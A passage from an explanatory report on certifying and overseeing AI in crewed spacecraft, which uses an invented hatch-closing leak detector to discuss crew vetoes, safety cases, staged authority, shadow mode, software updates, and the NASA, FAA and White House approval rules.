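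The crew mostly need the display to show evidence they can check for themselves. If it shows "Sound of escaping air, aft microphone," someone can go and listen, but a fluent paragraph about why the leak is probably aft gives them nothing to check.

### When a veto kills

On 26 September 1983 a Soyuz rocket caught fire on its launch pad in Kazakhstan with two cosmonauts on top. The flames had burned through the cables, and the crew had no way to start the escape system themselves. Two controllers had to send the command by radio, each pressing a separate button within seconds of the other. The capsule got away more than ten seconds after the fire began, moments before the rocket exploded. The two-person rule was there to prevent a needless escape, but it nearly killed the crew.

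Automatic systems have the advantage when a person is slower than the hazard or unable to act. In 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 blacked out in a hard turn, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System recovered the aircraft as it dived towards the ground. A system that waited for the pilot's approval would not have saved him. Hobbs and Li would therefore require a person's approval for decisions with long gaps between them, and let machines act under supervision where people are too slow.

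A rough calculation shows when letting the crew veto a hatch closure does more harm than good. Suppose that 1 mission in 100 has a leak so fast that there is no time to reverse a mistaken veto, and that a crew woken by the alarm wrongly vetoes 1 correct closure in 20 and dies. The veto then kills 5 crews per 10,000 missions. It could save at most 1, because the team allowed for 1 fatal wrong closure per 10,000 missions. The veto is therefore worth having only if crews wrongly use it in fewer than 1 in 100 of these leaks, and a few false alarms earlier in the voyage could easily push a tired crew past that rate.

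The value of the veto depends on the safeguards already in place. If there were no light beam and wrong closures were common, the same veto would save lives. The exception in clause 4.4.2 allows for this reasoning, but a programme would have to measure how often woken crews make the wrong decision, and nobody has done that for a hatch.

The crew can keep their authority over the response to a fast leak by deciding in advance whether the hatch may close automatically. Before going to sleep, the commander could confirm that everyone is in the same module, so that closing the hatch would not crush anyone or separate the crew, and then arm the automatic closure. On detecting a fast leak, conventional software would shut the hatch for ten seconds and compare the gauges. If the hole were on the far side, it would keep the hatch shut. If it were on the crew's side, it would let air back through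 a valve, reopen the hatch and sound the alarm. The crew would have lost about 2 kPa of pressure during the test. They would still have only about 3 minutes to respond, and oxygen masks within reach of the beds would help them more than any override.

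## Writing the safety case and widening authority in stages

The hatch team now has chamber tests, a proof, a light beam and records of night drills. Each supports a different statement about the hatch, and together they can still leave a gap that nobody notices. A safety case is a written argument that connects this evidence to one claim about the whole system. It divides that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. It also lists the assumptions the team accepts without testing, which a reviewer would do well to read first.

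NASA recommends a safety case before AI takes on a safety-critical role. The team can start from three existing guides, though all would need adapting for a crewed programme. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides model arguments written for Britain's defence research laboratory, covering hazard analysis, safety monitors, a learned sensor and changes to the system over time. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes the other two. AMLAS is a six-stage method for components that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and UL 4600 guides developers of fully automated vehicles through a safety case.

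### The hatch case on one page

In the invented example, conventional software acts alone on fast leaks. The network reports slow leaks, and the team eventually wants it to close the hatch if nobody objects within ten minutes. The top claim is that, on a 1,000-day mission, the crew's chance of dying because the hatch system misses a leak is at most 1 in 10,000, as is their chance of dying because it closes the hatch when it shouldn't.

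| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the ways the hatch can kill | Hazard analysis, operating envelope | Nobody has overlooked a use of the hatch |
| The network, alarm and crew together miss at most 1 leak in 100 | Chamber leaks, night drills | Such leaks occur on no more than 1 mission in 100 |
| Wrong closures almost never hurt anyone | Replayed cabin records, the proof, trials of the light beam | The beam and the network share almost no causes of failure |
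| The crew can overrule the network on slow leaks | Drills with planted wrong advice | Crews respond as fast in the second year as in the first |
| The version aboard is the version the team tested | Checksums, tests on the flight computer | Nobody changes the sensors or the cabin without reopening the case |

Writing the case this way shows which assumptions the top claim depends on most. One is the leak rate. If leaks are more common than the team assumed, the top claim can be false even though every test result stays the same. The team also needs to defend the step from the sub-claims to the top claim, because the sub-claims can all be true and the system still unsafe if the case leaves out a necessary one.

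### Listing reasons the claim might be false

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its manufacturer had produced a safety case for the aircraft not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the safety case had missed the most serious dangers. Anyone who writes a safety case runs this risk, because they know the desired conclusion before they start.

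John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed eliminative argumentation partly as a remedy. For each claim, the team writing the safety case lists reasons why it might be false, called defeaters, which often begin with "unless". The team then tries to remove each defeater with evidence or a design change. Confidence in the claim grows as defeaters are removed, and favourable results that remove none do not increase it.

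The claim that the hatch network misses fewer than 1 leak in 100 is based on a test in which it detected all 299 leaks in a vacuum chamber. The claim could be wrong for some kinds of leak, such as those in which debris also cuts a sensor cable. The evidence could be faulty, for instance if the team had tuned the network on some of the same leaks. Or the evidence could be sound but not support the claim, because a vacuum chamber has no crew and is quieter than a cabin in flight.

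The team can address the doubt about the severed cable by running another 299 leaks with a failed sensor, and the doubt about tuning by auditing the tuning records. Ground tests cannot resolve the doubt about cabin noise, so the team next needs to record a real cabin in flight. The method's developers would write the result as 2|3, meaning that two of the three doubts have been removed. This is not a probability of two-thirds, because the remaining doubt may be enough to defeat the claim.

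The method's weakness is that a team can remove only the doubts someone has thought of. Nobody would have written "unless the cabin cools" for the two-neuron network without already suspecting the fault. Outsiders can help find doubts the team has missed, especially if they have no stake in the launch date. Reviewers should also distrust a long list of removed doubts, because trivial ones are the easiest to add.

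### The robotic arm

In *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Casey, Naik and colleagues (2025) applied eliminative argumentation to a robotic arm used in human spaceflight. They built the argument while the system was still in development so they could use the doubts it raised to choose which tests to run.

The work came from MDA Space, the Canadian company behind the space station's robotic arm, and the consultancy Critical Systems Labs. The arm sends telemetry to the ground, where operators look for signs of failure before deciding on a manoeuvre. Fixed rules already check the data, but they are hard to extend to complicated anomalies, and people can miss subtle ones. The AI would add another check and show its results on the operators' display. It would not control the arm, but it would still need certification because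 MDA Space (2025) counts displaying time-critical telemetry to operators as a safety-critical function.

*Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025), presented at a European Space Agency conference, supports the top claim of its safety argument in two ways. It argues that the AI's actions are bounded, and that adding the AI brings a net reduction in risk compared with the same system without it. A net reduction is easier to support than an absolute limit on risk, because the AI doesn't have to be nearly perfect. But the comparison depends on the operators, who may behave differently once the AI is there.

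The team divided the comparison into cases. If the AI detects an anomaly, the alert helps only if an operator acts on it, and one doubt was that frequent false alarms would dull the operators' response. If the AI misses the anomaly, the arm is as safe as before only if the operators are still watching for anomalies themselves, and the doubt was that they would grow complacent.

Either doubt could reverse the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rules and the operators catch 90 of 100 anomalies and the AI would catch 95. If the operators stopped looking for themselves and dismissed 6 of the 95 correct alerts as false alarms, they would catch 89, and the arm would be less safe than it was without the AI.

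The early test results do little to settle the matter. In one group of tests, the team generated cases covering every combination of values for up to four inputs at a time. In the largest set, of 3,970 cases, the better models caught about 97 per cent of the anomalies but cleared only half of the harmless cases. The totals imply that no more than 14 cases were harmless, so these tests gave a good measure of missed anomalies but very little evidence about false alarms.

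Metamorphic tests, which check how an answer changes when the input changes in a known way, were more informative. For example, a harmless recording should still count as harmless after a shift of one second. The team had identified 15 such relations and reported results for five. The best models failed 30 of 150 tests on each of the five, and in four of those relations a failure meant that a trivial change had caused a false alarm. The identical counts are odd and may have a single cause. Even so, the doubt about dulled operators concerns false alarms like these.

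Gasperski and colleagues marked the rebuttal to one of the human doubts as unfinished. They were also still studying whether either kind of test could distinguish a good model from a poor one. An argument with its gaps marked is more useful to a certifier than one that looks complete, but it is not yet grounds for approval.

### Six stages of authority

Hobbs and colleagues' October 2026 framework for spacecraft autonomy describes a "trust gap", in which engineers have not tested these systems enough to trust them and so give them few chances to be tested. A programme can close this gap by widening the AI's authority in steps, each producing evidence for the next. The framework calls for criteria to move from one phase to the next. The conditions below, for the hatch, are invented.

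| Stage | Entry condition | Measure | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old data | Frozen weights, and records the network never trained on | False leak reports in 26 years of station pressure records | Four or more |
| Simulation | Replay passed, and the simulator matches some real chamber leaks | Lowest pressure reached in simulated slow leaks | Any leak that reaches 70 kPa before the hatch closes |
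| Hardware tests | A full set of simulations without a failure | Misses in 299 chamber leaks | One miss, or behaviour the simulator did not predict |
| Shadow mode | The crew's safety does not depend on the network | False leak reports in six months | One, or readings outside the training range |
| Advice | Six clean months in shadow mode | How often the crew reject planted wrong advice and follow right advice | Wrong advice followed or right advice dismissed in a drill |
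| Bounded action | Approval of the updated safety case | Review of every closure and every objection | A closure without a leak, or a change to the sensors, cabin or weights |

The limits on false reports are strict because, with the light beam in place, the network is allowed only about 4 wrong commands in a million hours. If the network stayed within that allowance, the chance of four false reports in the station's records would be less than 2 per cent, as would the chance of one in six months of flight.

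Replay comes first because it takes few resources. Spacecraft testers often feed software pre-recorded data, which confirms that the program runs. But according to Hobbs and colleagues, this method doesn't let them evaluate how the software's decisions change what happens next. Suppose a recording covers a leak during which the hatch stayed open. If the network orders the hatch closed two minutes in, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would happen in the cabin.

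In a closed-loop simulation, the simulated hatch closes when the network orders it to, and the network's next readings reflect the closure. Hobbs and colleagues require closed loops at every later stage. They connect the flight computer to the simulator for processor tests, then add the real control board and reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite, for hardware tests.

Their own project shows why the later stages are useful. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. The processor tests revealed an error in how the pointing commands were calculated, and showed that the controller was sending commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between manoeuvres. Eight tests are too few to measure a failure rate, but a handful can expose a mistake that occurs every time.

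The controller then flew on a shoebox-sized satellite, where it had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target and keep it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, it correctly gave up the target to stay clear of the Sun. The AI watchdog monitoring the network had begun to predict worse pointing at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier.

Ground tests matched the flight closely, with pointing typically within 5 degrees. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the actual starting conditions, which nobody can know precisely beforehand. The match is therefore good evidence that the simulators were accurate, but weaker evidence that a programme could forecast a particular flight. The team also skipped the stage in which robots or drones imitate a spacecraft's motion, mainly because the task involved no sensing. The hatch task is mostly sensing,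 so its team would need a full-size mock-up of the cabin, with fans running and people moving about.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the network receives live readings from the cabin and logs each decision with a timestamp, but it is not wired to the hatch motor. Its decisions also stay off the crew's display, because showing them would amount to giving the crew advice. The programme must agree beforehand what to do if the network reports a leak that nobody else has noticed. It would be reasonable to send such reports to Mission Control while the ordinary alarm continues to protect the crew.

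Anderson and Simske (2025), in *Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations*, recommend first running the AI beside people or existing automation while engineers compare the decisions. They suggest that the first such flight could be on an uncrewed cargo ship. That protects the crew, but it is a limited test for a leak detector. Nobody is opening hatches, exercising or blocking vents, so an absence of false reports on that flight is weak evidence that the detector would avoid them in a crewed cabin.

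AstroForge, a private company that hopes to mine asteroids, plans to test its autonomous software in shadow mode before relying on it to run an uncrewed spacecraft called Autonomy-1, due to launch in 2027. In a statement quoted by Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, the company said the mission would be the first to run from separation to completion without a single command from the ground. Testing in shadow mode first is right, but the schedule leaves little time between flights. AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2 Launching 2027* gives the same launch year for DeepSpace-2, the company's next spacecraft. DeepSpace-2 was to share a launch with the lunar lander IM-3, which has slipped into 2027, as Foust (2026) reported in October in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*. If DeepSpace-2 carries the shadow test, engineers will have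 less than a year to study the records before Autonomy-1 flies.

AstroForge is risking only its own spacecraft, and a crewed programme would need much stronger evidence from the same method. Six months of shadow mode without a false report would support only a false-report rate below 1 in about 1,460 hours, and that limit is some 160 times the rate allowed for the hatch network. Shadow mode can therefore do little to confirm a good network, but it is useful for catching a bad one, because a single false report would be strong evidence against it.

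Emergencies are even harder to observe. If a leak that requires closing the hatch occurs on 1 mission in 100, a programme would have to fly 69 missions in shadow mode to have a 50% chance of seeing one. Evidence about missed leaks will come almost entirely from vacuum chamber tests, however long the network runs in orbit.

Shadow mode also cannot show how events would have unfolded if the AI had acted. Suppose the AI logs an order to close the hatch at 14:02, and a crew member finds a loose vent valve at 14:09 and shuts it. Closing the hatch might have prevented seven minutes of air loss, or it might have cut the crew member off from the valve. Engineers can simulate events from the cabin's recorded state at 14:02, but they would have to guess how the crew would have reacted.

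Even when the network's logged decisions match the crew's actions, the match can mislead. Once the crew close the hatch, the pressure on their side stops falling, so the network's next decision is about a situation they have already corrected. When the logged decision differs from the crew's, the crew may be wrong, so reviewers need to establish afterwards whether there was a leak.

Shield AI (2026) announced tests with the company Sedaro, whose onboard simulators are meant to let operators check the consequences of an AI's decision before a spacecraft carries it out. Such simulations would help with orbits and batteries, which follow known equations. For the hatch, they would give the crew a quick estimate of the pressure on each side after a closure, but they could not work out from the air pressure where an injured astronaut was lying.

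Shadow mode cannot settle the doubts raised in the robotic-arm study about alert fatigue and complacency, because operators do not see the AI's alerts or use the AI. A programme can begin to test for these problems only when it starts showing the crew the AI's advice.

### Advice, then bounded action

AI should first advise on something harmless. Anderson and Simske suggest using it for environmental monitoring or scheduling before giving it any part in decisions. The hatch network could start by displaying its estimate of the leak rate without recommending a closure. It can then move on to recommendations, with drills that score the crew and the network together.

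An action is bounded if the team can calculate the worst result of a mistake in advance. The ten-minute wait, the light beam and the valve would set that limit for the hatch. So far, learned components have had this kind of authority only on uncrewed craft. The U.S. Air Force's *AI in Space* (2026) describes a neural network that controlled a satellite's orientation, whereas earlier AI had managed sensors and payloads.

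Raising the network's authority should require approval from the people who accepted the safety case, but any one crew member should be able to lower it without discussion. A tired crew might put off lowering it if they had to hold a meeting first. Some triggers, such as a failed sensor, should lower it automatically.

Managers are most tempted to widen the network's authority too quickly during a quiet period. If nothing has leaked for a year, the network has not been tested at its main job, but those under pressure can easily mistake this for success. Each increase in authority should therefore depend on resolving a specific doubt, not only on time passing.

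### What changes after launch

Chance and colleagues note that most standards assume developers can fully specify a system's requirements before it goes into operation. That assumption will probably not hold for a learned component on a three-year voyage, even if nobody retrains it, because the cabin and sensors will change.

Dust could build up on the cabin thermometer until it registers only half of any change in temperature. An airtight cabin that cools by 4 °C in a minute loses 1.4 kPa of pressure. From that 1.4, the good version of the two-neuron network would subtract only 0.7 for cooling, when it should subtract the full 1.4, and then its limit of 0.6. That leaves 0.1, which is above zero, so the network would report a leak that does not exist. The mathematical proof that this could not happen was correct, but it assumed a working thermometer. A second thermometer beside the first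 would let ordinary software check that assumption every minute.

A larger cabin can cause the opposite mistake. If a module of 120 cubic metres docks with the spacecraft, the small hole lowers the pressure by only 0.55 kPa a minute. That is below the network's limit, so the network would miss a leak it used to detect.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer becomes sluggish | The proof, and all results for cooling cabins | Trials of the light beam, drills with the hatch handle |
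| A large module docks | Leak trials, calculated response times | The proof for a sound cabin, trials of the light beam |
| Retrained weights | Replay, leak trials, the proof, the record from shadow mode | Hazard analysis, the simulator, trials of the light beam |
| New version of a language model | All tests of its answers, and the crew's drills with the old version | Limits on what its output can do |

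The team can draw up such a table from the assumptions in the safety case. If it has linked each result to the conditions under which that result holds, it can see which claims a change of thermometer affects. Otherwise, it must either repeat all the work or guess which results still hold.

Retraining during a long mission lets a network learn from records of the actual cabin, which are better than a simulator's and accumulate every day. But some of those records may come from a cabin with a fault. Crews on the International Space Station spent years hunting small air leaks, first noticed in 2019, in a tunnel of the Russian segment. A team that labelled those years of readings as harmless would teach its network to treat a slow leak as normal.

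Hobbs and colleagues expect in-flight learning to arrive in phases. At present, engineers train the network on the ground and fly it frozen. Next, they may continue training on the ground with new data and send up periodic updates. Training on the spacecraft itself may become possible later, but it would leave little time for testing before use, so safety would depend heavily on watchdogs and run-time filters. They consider the verification steps for these later phases unsettled. For the hatch, a programme could now defend only the first two phases, because the filters cannot check whether the network is right about a leak.

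### Approving an update from Earth, and undoing it

Sending a neural network to a spacecraft after launch is already practical. Advanced Space, which operates the small lunar orbiter CAPSTONE, sent one to the spacecraft and reported on its first two experiments. The first had a software failure, which accidentally tested the onboard error handling. In the second, the network designed a manoeuvre, and a separate onboard safety check validated it. The team had a fallback in place before it needed one, and a crewed programme should do the same.

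A 24-minute radio delay hardly matters when approving an update that took months to test. The officials who accepted the original safety case can approve the new version from Earth after reviewing which evidence no longer applies and the tests that replaced it. The commander should be able to refuse or postpone an update, since only the crew know whether they are in the middle of a repair. The crew should not be able to approve a new version by themselves, because they have no vacuum chamber and no independent reviewers.

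Testing limits how often networks can be updated. Each retrained network must be tested on a new set of chamber leaks, which takes about 100 days, so a 1,000-day mission has room for at most nine or ten updates, and fewer if engineers need time to investigate failures. If a supplier replaces its language model every few months, the programme would probably have to keep one version for the whole voyage.

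Once the update arrives, the flight computer should store it beside the old version and check it for transmission errors. The new network then runs in shadow mode while the old one keeps its authority. Comparing the two is more useful than the first shadow flight because both networks receive the same readings. If the update was meant to correct mistakes in cooling cabins, the networks should differ in cooling cabins and almost nowhere else. Any other disagreement is a reason to delay the switch. The switch should happen when the crew are awake and no critical operation is under way.

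Anderson and Simske recommend logging every update in a secure system and archiving earlier versions so that a crew can restore them. The crew must be able to do this without help from Earth, because for about two weeks every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft. A crew that noticed a fault during that period would have to restore the old version itself, so approval of each update should include permission to undo it.

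Reverting to an earlier version of the network restores its weights, but the evidence for that version may no longer apply if the crew have replaced a sensor or docked a module since it last flew. The archive should record the sensors and cabin layout for which the team tested each version, and the flight computer should load only a version that matches the current spacecraft. If none matches, the crew switch the network off and rely on the 85 kPa alarm, the gauges and the hatch handle. They should rehearse responding to a leak this way before launch and again during the voyage.

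## Who can approve it: NASA, private flights and Europe

Who has the power to accept the hatch team's safety case depends on who owns the spacecraft, where it is going and who is aboard. On a NASA mission, about eight officials would have some say over the hatch network. On a private flight with no NASA astronauts, quite possibly nobody in government would examine it.

### From the programme manager to the certificate

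At NASA, the programme manager is responsible for compliance throughout. The human-rating rules do not bind contractors by themselves, so NASA expects the manager to write them into specifications, contract clauses and statements of work. This matters more for a learned component than for ordinary code, because if the contract for the hatch doesn't ask for the training records, the company that built the network can keep them, and nobody further up the contracting chain can check what the network learned from.

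Three officials at headquarters hold Technical Authority: the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer. The first two delegate it through the directors of NASA's centres. Under a one-year interim directive (NASA, 2025), the chief health and medical officer instead delegates it to the chief medical officer at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, who delegates it to a representative in each programme. Both medical officers must be physicians, but the representative need not be.

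Each centre director also appoints a software Technical Authority. According to NASA, that person approves waivers of the software rules that the agency leaves to its centres. The hatch network needs a waiver of the traceability rule. If that rule is among those left to the centre, the only formal decision about the network's internal workings could be made by one software specialist.

NASA also runs an independent verification and validation programme, whose engineers analyse the software of major projects separately from the developers. They report problems but do not grant approval. NASA lists their reports, evidence that the override works and any waivers among the contents of a software certification package. For a network, their most useful contribution would be to withhold the final set of chamber leaks from the hatch team, so that the team could not tune the network on it. NASA's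 general rules don't require this, but an individual programme could.

The director of the Johnson Space Center, where the astronauts are based, accepts the risk on the crew's behalf. The final approver depends on the vehicle. Under NPR 8705.2C, the Administrator is the authority for human-rating, but for lunar landers and other deep-space systems, the Associate Administrator, NASA's most senior civil servant, grants the certificate.

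That signature comes shortly before launch. NASA finished signing the certification for SpaceX's Crew Dragon on 10 November 2020, according to SciTechDaily, and the first operational crew launched five days later. An official who first saw the evidence for a neural network at that point would have to choose between accepting it and stopping a launch. The earlier design reviews are meant to prevent this, but they don't suit neural networks well. A team might retrain the network after the critical design review, so reviewers at that stage would be approving a plan for training and testing it.

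Anyone in the chain, including a contractor's engineer, can raise a formal dissent, which goes to successively higher managers and can reach the Administrator. An engineer who knew that the team had reused its test leaks could use this process to hold up approval, although doing so a week before launch would take some courage.

### What they would judge the network by

| Official | Decision about the hatch network | Criterion today |
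|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Whether to use it, and what evidence the builder must hand over | The programme's requirements and contract |
| Software Technical Authority | Relief from traceability | A risk evaluation, with no test specific to AI |
| Engineering and safety authorities | Whether the alarm, the light beam and the crew protect against its mistakes | Failure tolerance, hazard analysis, and guidance on AI safety cases |
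| Chief health and medical officer | Whether people can work safely with it | NASA's standard for crew health and human factors |
| Director of the Johnson Space Center | Whether the crew should bear the remaining risk | Judgement, informed by the loss-of-crew estimate |
| Administrator or Associate Administrator | The certificate for the whole system | The evidence and the other officials' positions |

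Of the binding requirements, the medical authority's come closest to describing an AI. In its overview of the health standard, NASA marks the ones that count towards human-rating. They include "Automation Failure Recovery", "Decision Aid Clarity" and "Decision Aid Limitation Notification", as well as several on hatches, covering operating time, force and the view through to the other side. A hatch display that never showed uncertainty would probably conflict with the requirement on limitations. These requirements cover what the crew can see and do, but they do not help anyone decide whether the network misses 1 leak in 100 or 1 in 10.

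An AI that helps with diagnosis might instead reach the same doctors through NASA's process for moving medical products from research into operations. The chief medical officer at Johnson checks the product's compliance, instructions for use, feasibility and benefit, then approves, rejects or defers it. This process also sets no general accuracy threshold.

### Waivers, and rules that do not apply

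A deviation releases a programme from a requirement before NASA formally finalises that requirement, and a waiver does so afterwards. Tailoring includes an earlier step, in which the programme manager and the Technical Authorities decide which requirements apply to the mission. The hatch team could argue at that stage that traceability to code does not apply to a file of weights. If the reviewers agreed, there would be no waiver for a senior official to question later. NASA's medical authority requests a written reason whenever a programme declares one of its standards inapplicable, so an investigator would at least have a record of that decision.

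Requests that raise the risk go to more senior people. On medical and human-factors rules, officials below headquarters can settle only requests that leave the risk unchanged or reduce it. The chief health and medical officer decides the rest, as well as high-consequence matters such as life support, crew survival and docking. NASA recommends that the file include every concern people raised and the name of the manager who accepts the risk. The hatch team could include among those concerns the doubts its safety case has not resolved, starting with the noise of a real cabin.

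### What changes beyond Earth orbit

NASA has a separate rulebook for crewed systems that go beyond low Earth orbit, HEOMD-003, *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024). Revision B took effect on 21 May 2024. It covers landers, habitats and surface vehicles, while the Orion capsule, its rocket and their ground systems remain under NPR 8705.2C, so a single Moon landing falls under both sets of rules.

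Revision B treats all the vehicles on a mission as one system, and each must meet the requirements or take on a share of them. It also changed the wording on how programmes should use autonomy to control hazards, and clarified that human-rating certifies a design. A separate flight-readiness review before each mission confirms that the hardware and software about to fly stay within that design. Retraining a neural network can change what the system does without changing any drawings or code, so programmes should treat the weights as part of the certified design. If a change worries the programme manager, a Technical Authority or the director of Johnson Space Center, any one of them can send it back for recertification of the parts it affects.

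Waivers of the main technical requirements need an endorsement from the head of the mission directorate (the headquarters division in charge) and agreement from the three chiefs and the director of Johnson, who represents the crew. Waivers of the supporting standards, which include the software rules, need agreement only from the responsible Technical Authorities, though the director of Johnson may review them. For example, the director would have to agree to a waiver of the requirement for a backup on the hatch, but not to a waiver of the traceability requirement.

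For faults that hit every copy of the software at once, Bayt gives a programme three options: build the system so that something else controls the hazard, recover the software in time, or accept the risk. The document's examples are crashes, such as a division by zero, which restarting a computer can fix. But a restarted hatch network would give the same wrong answer from the same readings. That leaves the first option for slow leaks, where the 85 kPa alarm and the crew can control the hazard without the network. Accepting the risk would require a rationale based on how carefully the team developed the software, which is weaker evidence for a network than for code that reviewers can read.

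For hazards without a backup, HEOMD-003 has a route that looks more promising for a learned component. In selected cases, a programme can show reliability by test, with "appropriate confidence limits" and results "substantially anchored in actual test data". Tests on three hundred leaks in a vacuum chamber would fit that description rather well. But the approach comes from hardware, and the clause that divides the loss-of-crew limit into reliability targets applies only to hardware, so NASA would give the hatch team no figure to meet. Reviewers would also consider how long the crew are exposed, how quickly harm follows, which design standards apply and what flight history exists. With the hatch network, the crew would be exposed for 1,000 days and harm could follow in as little as three minutes. No applicable design standard was written for neural networks, and the hatch network has no flight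 history.

The example mission goes to Mars, but HEOMD-003 leaves further requirements for Mars landers, surface systems and transport vehicles to later work. The offices HEOMD-003 names have also changed. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) reported in May that NASA had merged its exploration and space operations directorates into a Human Spaceflight Mission Directorate under Lori Glaze. If SpaceX asks for a waiver of manual control on its Starship lander, she would presumably have to endorse it.

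### Whether the reviewers can do the work

Approval by independent officials protects a crew only if those officials have the time, staff and access to find problems. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, published its 2025 annual report on 25 February 2026. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel set four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. It worried that staff losses, changes of leadership and uncertain budgets would weaken oversight at NASA. SpaceQ reported that cuts would leave the agency with its smallest workforce since 1960.

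The panel's criticism of contracts applies even more directly to AI. NASA bought Starliner and Dragon under fixed-price contracts with terms meant for commercial services, although both vehicles were still in development. The panel found that this made responsibilities unclear and reduced NASA's ability to oversee the engineering. An inspector who arrives late can still read the code of ordinary software, but has little to inspect in a neural network without a right to see the training data. A company that regards that data as a trade secret has a reason to refuse.

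The panel can only advise. Two days after its report, NASA changed the Artemis III mission from a Moon landing to a docking test in Earth orbit, which addressed the panel's complaint about too many first attempts on one flight. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman told CBS News that the agency and the panel had not really collaborated and that the panel's observations were "pretty obvious". To improve oversight, he promised a new approach to buying spacecraft and said NASA would bring some contractors' jobs back into the civil service. Neither step provides reviewers who know how to examine a neural network, and the panel's principle of adequate resources should include a few.

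### The White House rules on AI

US government agencies must also follow general rules on AI. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as health and safety. The memorandum exempts national security systems but has no exemption for spacecraft. On a plain reading, it covers a neural network that closes a hatch on a NASA vehicle. It is less clear whether it covers AI on a lander that a company owns and operates for NASA.

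Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place. They must test such AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where appropriate. These duties overlap heavily with NASA's own. The fail-safe is hard to apply to the hatch, because neither open nor closed is always safe. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk, so that officer could also have a say in approving the hatch system. The memorandum sets no limit on error rates, and a programme that met it would still have to persuade the Technical Authorities.

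### A private flight with no NASA astronauts

If a company puts the same hatch software in its own spacecraft and sells seats for a week in orbit, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses the launch and the return. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* explains that the agency protects people on the ground and other users of the airspace, but does not certify that a vehicle is safe for those aboard. When NASA buys seats on a commercial capsule, the FAA still protects the public, and NASA looks after its crew. NASA does not have that role on a flight with none of its astronauts aboard.

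Section 450.141 of the FAA's licensing regulations covers any software or data that could endanger the public by working, malfunctioning or failing to work. The operator must rank each item by how much control it has over a hazard and how severe the hazard is, write safety requirements for it, and verify them. An independent team must test the most critical items. Because the rule covers data as well as software, a company could not avoid it by classifying a neural network's weights as data. The operator must trace requirements to test evidence, which the hatch team can do, but need not trace them into the code.

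This rule would clearly cover a learned program that steered the capsule home, since a mistake could bring the vehicle down on a town. It usually would not cover the decision about the hatch, because a leak in orbit threatens only the people aboard, unless it disables a pilot whom the operator needs for a safe return. The FAA treats the flight crew as part of the system that protects the public, so it requires life support and fire protection on launch and re-entry vehicles. It could not use the same reasoning to require that the network find an injured passenger.

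Passengers get information instead of certification. The operator must tell them in writing about the known hazards, the possibility of unknown ones, the safety record of the vehicle and similar vehicles, and the lack of government certification. They can ask questions before giving written consent. A miss rate of 1 leak in 100 ought to count as a known hazard, but few passengers could judge whether the test that produced that number was sound. They must also sign a waiver of claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), so a court is less likely to examine the network afterwards.

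This warning is required even if NASA has approved the same vehicle. As NASA was finishing its certification of Dragon, Ground Based Space Matters' *Space Safety Certifications* pointed out that SpaceX would still have to tell private passengers that the government had not certified the spacecraft. A prospective customer could easily miss the distinction.

In 2004, Congress barred the FAA from writing most occupant-safety rules so that the industry could gain experience. It has extended the ban several times, and the ban now runs until 1 January 2028. In 2023, the FAA expected a final rule to take about five years from the launch of an industry advisory committee. Some of that preparation is done, but binding rules still look unlikely before the end of the decade. The agency plans to write performance-based rules, which could suit learned components if it can define adequate performance.

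As an exception, the FAA may regulate a design feature at once if the feature kills or seriously injures someone aboard, or contributes to an event with a high risk of doing so, but it doesn't have to. The only event that met this test by May 2025 was the 2014 crash of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, and the agency issued no new rule. Under the present law, a first federal rule on AI and passenger safety could come early only after such an event.

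The FAA's *Recommended Practices for Human Space Flight Occupant Safety*, updated in 2023, offers advice on protecting the people aboard. Companies are not required to follow it, but the agency hopes that standards bodies will build on it. The licensing rules may also change. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Transportation Department to revise or rescind parts of Part 450, which contains the software rule, to speed up licensing. Loosening Part 450 would reduce the scrutiny of guidance software, but the hatch already receives almost none.

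### Private space stations

NASA plans to close the International Space Station in 2030 and then send its astronauts to commercial stations. These stations fit none of the arrangements described so far. The FAA's authority covers launch and re-entry, and as of May 2025 no federal agency regulated the safety of people on a commercial craft in orbit. HEOMD-003 applies only beyond low Earth orbit. NPR 8705.2C applies to systems that NASA develops, and to other systems only if a separate agreement extends it to them.

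NASA's power over such a station would therefore come from its contract as a customer. Agency policy requires NASA to analyse the risk before sending its people into designs it does not control, and it could refuse to send them. The safety panel wants NASA to define its roles and authority on platforms it will neither own nor operate. Until NASA does so, a station's owner could install a learned hatch controller, retrain it a year later and tell NASA only what the contract required.

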